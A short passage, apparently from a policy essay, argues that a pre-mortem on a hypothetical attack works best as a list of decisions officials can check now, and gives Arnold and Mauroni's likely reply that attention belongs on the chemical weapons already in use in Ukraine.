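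The pre-mortem is more useful as a list of decisions to check now. Officials can check whether a particular mistake is already happening without first deciding how likely an attack is, and correcting it may take little effort. Arnold and Mauroni would presumably reply that officials have limited time, and that working on an imagined attack leaves less of it for the chemical weapons in use in Ukraine.
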